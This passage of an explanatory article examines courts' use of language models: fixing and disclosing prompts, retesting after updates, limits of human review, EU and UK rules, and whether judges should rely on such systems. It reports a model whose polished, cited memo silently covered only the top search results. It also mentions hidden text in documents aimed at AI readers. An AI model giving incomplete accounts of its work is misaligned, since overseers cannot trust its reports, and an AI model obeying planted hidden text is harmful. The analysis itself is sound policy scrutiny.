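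Few individual judges could run such tests. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes a proposal for public bodies to run them where resources allow, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for facial recognition. If money is short, these bodies would prioritise areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot for advice. Independent testing also depends on access to the products. According to Ho and Martin, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which sell the legal research tools that many judges use, opted out of some efforts to compare products.

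### Fixing and disclosing the prompt

If judges write a new prompt for each case, the court cannot know in advance how the model will behave, because test results apply only to the prompts tested. A fixed prompt solves this problem and makes it harder to reword a question until the model gives the preferred answer. The court should also fix the model, its settings, the retrieved documents and the number of runs, since any of these can change a verdict.

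Disclosure lets a litigant who sees "excuse delays that harmed nobody" in the prompt argue that the statute doesn't allow that exception. Grimmelmann and colleagues add that parties can ask the model how a court would rule and settle without a lawsuit, as supporters of AI interpretation hope, only if they can anticipate the court's prompt and settings. If they have to negotiate or litigate those choices in each dispute, they save less, and parties who cannot afford technical experts suffer most.

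If a court discloses its exact prompt, a party could try hundreds of drafts of its brief on the same model and submit the one that won most often. Keeping the prompt secret would reduce this gaming, but the losing side couldn't challenge an instruction that may have decided the case. Disclosure seems better for courts because they normally have to give reasons. They could limit the gaming by testing how much a verdict depends on how each side writes its brief.

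A fixed prompt can also disadvantage every claimant if its wording happens to favour the city. One remedy is to approve several paraphrases in advance, run all of them, and show the judge every result. If the verdicts differ, the judge learns that the model has no stable answer, which a single run would not reveal.

### Retesting after updates

A test result applies to one version of one model. In the reruns of Horvat's appeal, the average gap between the models' affirmance rates and the human judges' ranged from seven percentage points for GPT-4.1 at one temperature to 60 for Gemini 3 Pro. Replacing one model with another could therefore greatly change a court's decisions. The court would have to repeat all four parts of the test after every update, including the instruction test, because a prompt that had little effect on the old model may strongly affect the new one.

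Courts may not know when a vendor updates its model. Ho and Martin therefore want software that records the model and version behind each answer, and contracts that require vendors to announce significant changes. They also want to limit vendors' ability to give judges a different product from everyone else's. They point to Uber, which showed police regulators a fake version of its app with nonexistent cars. AI companies are often parties to lawsuits, which would give them a motive to do the same to courts, though Ho and Martin do not claim that any has.

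### What a human reviewer can miss

Most proposals for judicial AI rely on a human to check the result. Human review works best for errors visible on the page, but it misses some of those too. Ho and Martin report that two federal judges acknowledged their staff had used AI to draft orders containing fabricated material. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and said the court had denied motions it had in fact granted.

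A reviewer is even less likely to notice that the prompt affected the decision. A model can write a convincing opinion for either side of a close appeal, and a judge who sees only one opinion has no reason to suspect that the model was nearly as likely to write the opposite one.

The quality of the reasoning is also a weak guide to whether the verdict is right. In the human rights cases, the composite score would rank a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score has the flaws described above, and a human expert might do better than the models that graded the answers, but a polished opinion still should not reassure a reviewer very much.

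In long research tasks, a model can also leave out material without the reader noticing. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to examine public comments on the repeal of US environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, it produced a structured memo with citations from a docket of 88,800 comments. They had to inspect its individual steps to learn that it had read only the top ten results of each search. A judge who received only the memo could check every quotation and still not know which objections were missing.

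Time pressure makes thorough review less likely. As Engel and colleagues point out, a judge with a heavy caseload will be tempted to trust the draft. *Law360's* *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect this when a document has no obvious fabrications. Logs of the prompts and drafts would help with detection. A court could also have the judge record a provisional verdict before seeing the model's, then track how often the judge switches to agree with it. This would show how much influence the draft has, though frequent switching would not prove that the judge was deferring too much, since the draft may have included something the judge had missed.

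### What the official rules cover

The EU AI Act treats AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk. The same category covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The Act's list of banned practices does not include AI judging, although its preamble says that a human must make the final decision. Engel and colleagues therefore overstate the law a little when they write that the Act makes it illegal to delegate judging to AI outright.

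The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation, logs, suitable accuracy and human oversight, and overseers must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as this one. Courts and suppliers need to check which date now applies. The duties do not specifically mention prompts, but if a system prompt can change the verdict, it would be hard to document a judicial system's accuracy properly without including that prompt.

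Guidance for judges in England and Wales warns that the quality of an answer depends partly on the prompt, and that documents may contain hidden text meant for an AI system to read. This advice is useful for getting accurate answers and spotting manipulation, but it does not address whether a judge may tell a model to be a realist. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has also published guidelines for courts, which stress human oversight.

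The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. Ho and Martin report that it covers the use, purchase and security of AI tools and cautions against delegating core judicial functions. The guidance isn't public, so litigants cannot tell whether it addresses prompts. In the Northwestern survey, a third of judges permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, about a fifth prohibited it, 18 percent discouraged it, and 24 percent had no official policy.

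### Should judges use these systems at all?

Grimmelman and colleagues argue that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, because nobody has shown that the models' interpretations are reliable or measure what they are supposed to, and a persuasive opinion doesn't prove that sound legal reasoning produced it. They do not claim that judging is inherently human. They would still let judges ask a model for counterarguments, because a judge can assess an argument whatever its source. The danger is that a judge will treat the model's better argument for one side as evidence that the side is right.

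Better test results would not remove Pruss and Allen's objection. They argue that interpreting law requires value judgments, which judges have a duty to make themselves. Even if a model predicted perfectly what the public thought a law meant, its output would only amount to an opinion poll, and judges may not decide cases by poll. Pruss and Allen would allow a judge to consult a model about the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", as flawed evidence comparable to a dictionary, but never to ask it whether a parent with a baby stroller broke the rule against vehicles in the park.

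This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. If everyone agrees about what the parent did, the meaning of "vehicle" can settle the case, so when a judge relies on the model's definition, that definition largely determines the outcome. Pruss and Allen notice the same difficulty in the work of Judge Newsom, who insists that no judge should apply a model's definition mechanically but sometimes seems to do so in his own procedure.

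Ho and Martin think courts need to learn more before deciding which tasks to give AI. They propose a "playground" run by the judiciary, where judges could put the same question to several models, inspect the steps, and compare the results with known outcomes. It could begin with public records only. Judges and clerks would also share what they learned, including cases where a small change of wording altered the answer. They argue that a ban would leave judges unable to scrutinise tools that lawyers will use anyway. Money is not the main obstacle, since Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and model costs in the tens of thousands of dollars a month.

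A playground could also create false confidence. Newsom asked three models the same question ten times each and found their similar answers reassuring. Grimmelman and colleagues reply that consistency doesn't make an answer correct. The comparison with known outcomes is therefore the most important part of Ho and Martin's proposal. It is also the hardest part to provide for the open questions that judges most want help with.

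Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving some low-stakes disputes where the rules are applied mechanically and society agrees that they should be. Human judges would review the results, much as courts now review decisions by government agencies, and would keep ultimate control because that agreement may not last. The AAA-ICDR's system is close to this model because it is narrow and supervised, although construction disputes are not always mechanical. The proposal leaves out the cases where a judicial philosophy would matter most, so there is little need for a realist prompt.

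Posner and Saran are more troubled by what would happen if prompting succeeded. A model that perfectly imitated the human judges in the war crimes experiment would be swayed by sympathy without mentioning it, so readers could not tell from its written opinions why people had won or lost. They doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge.
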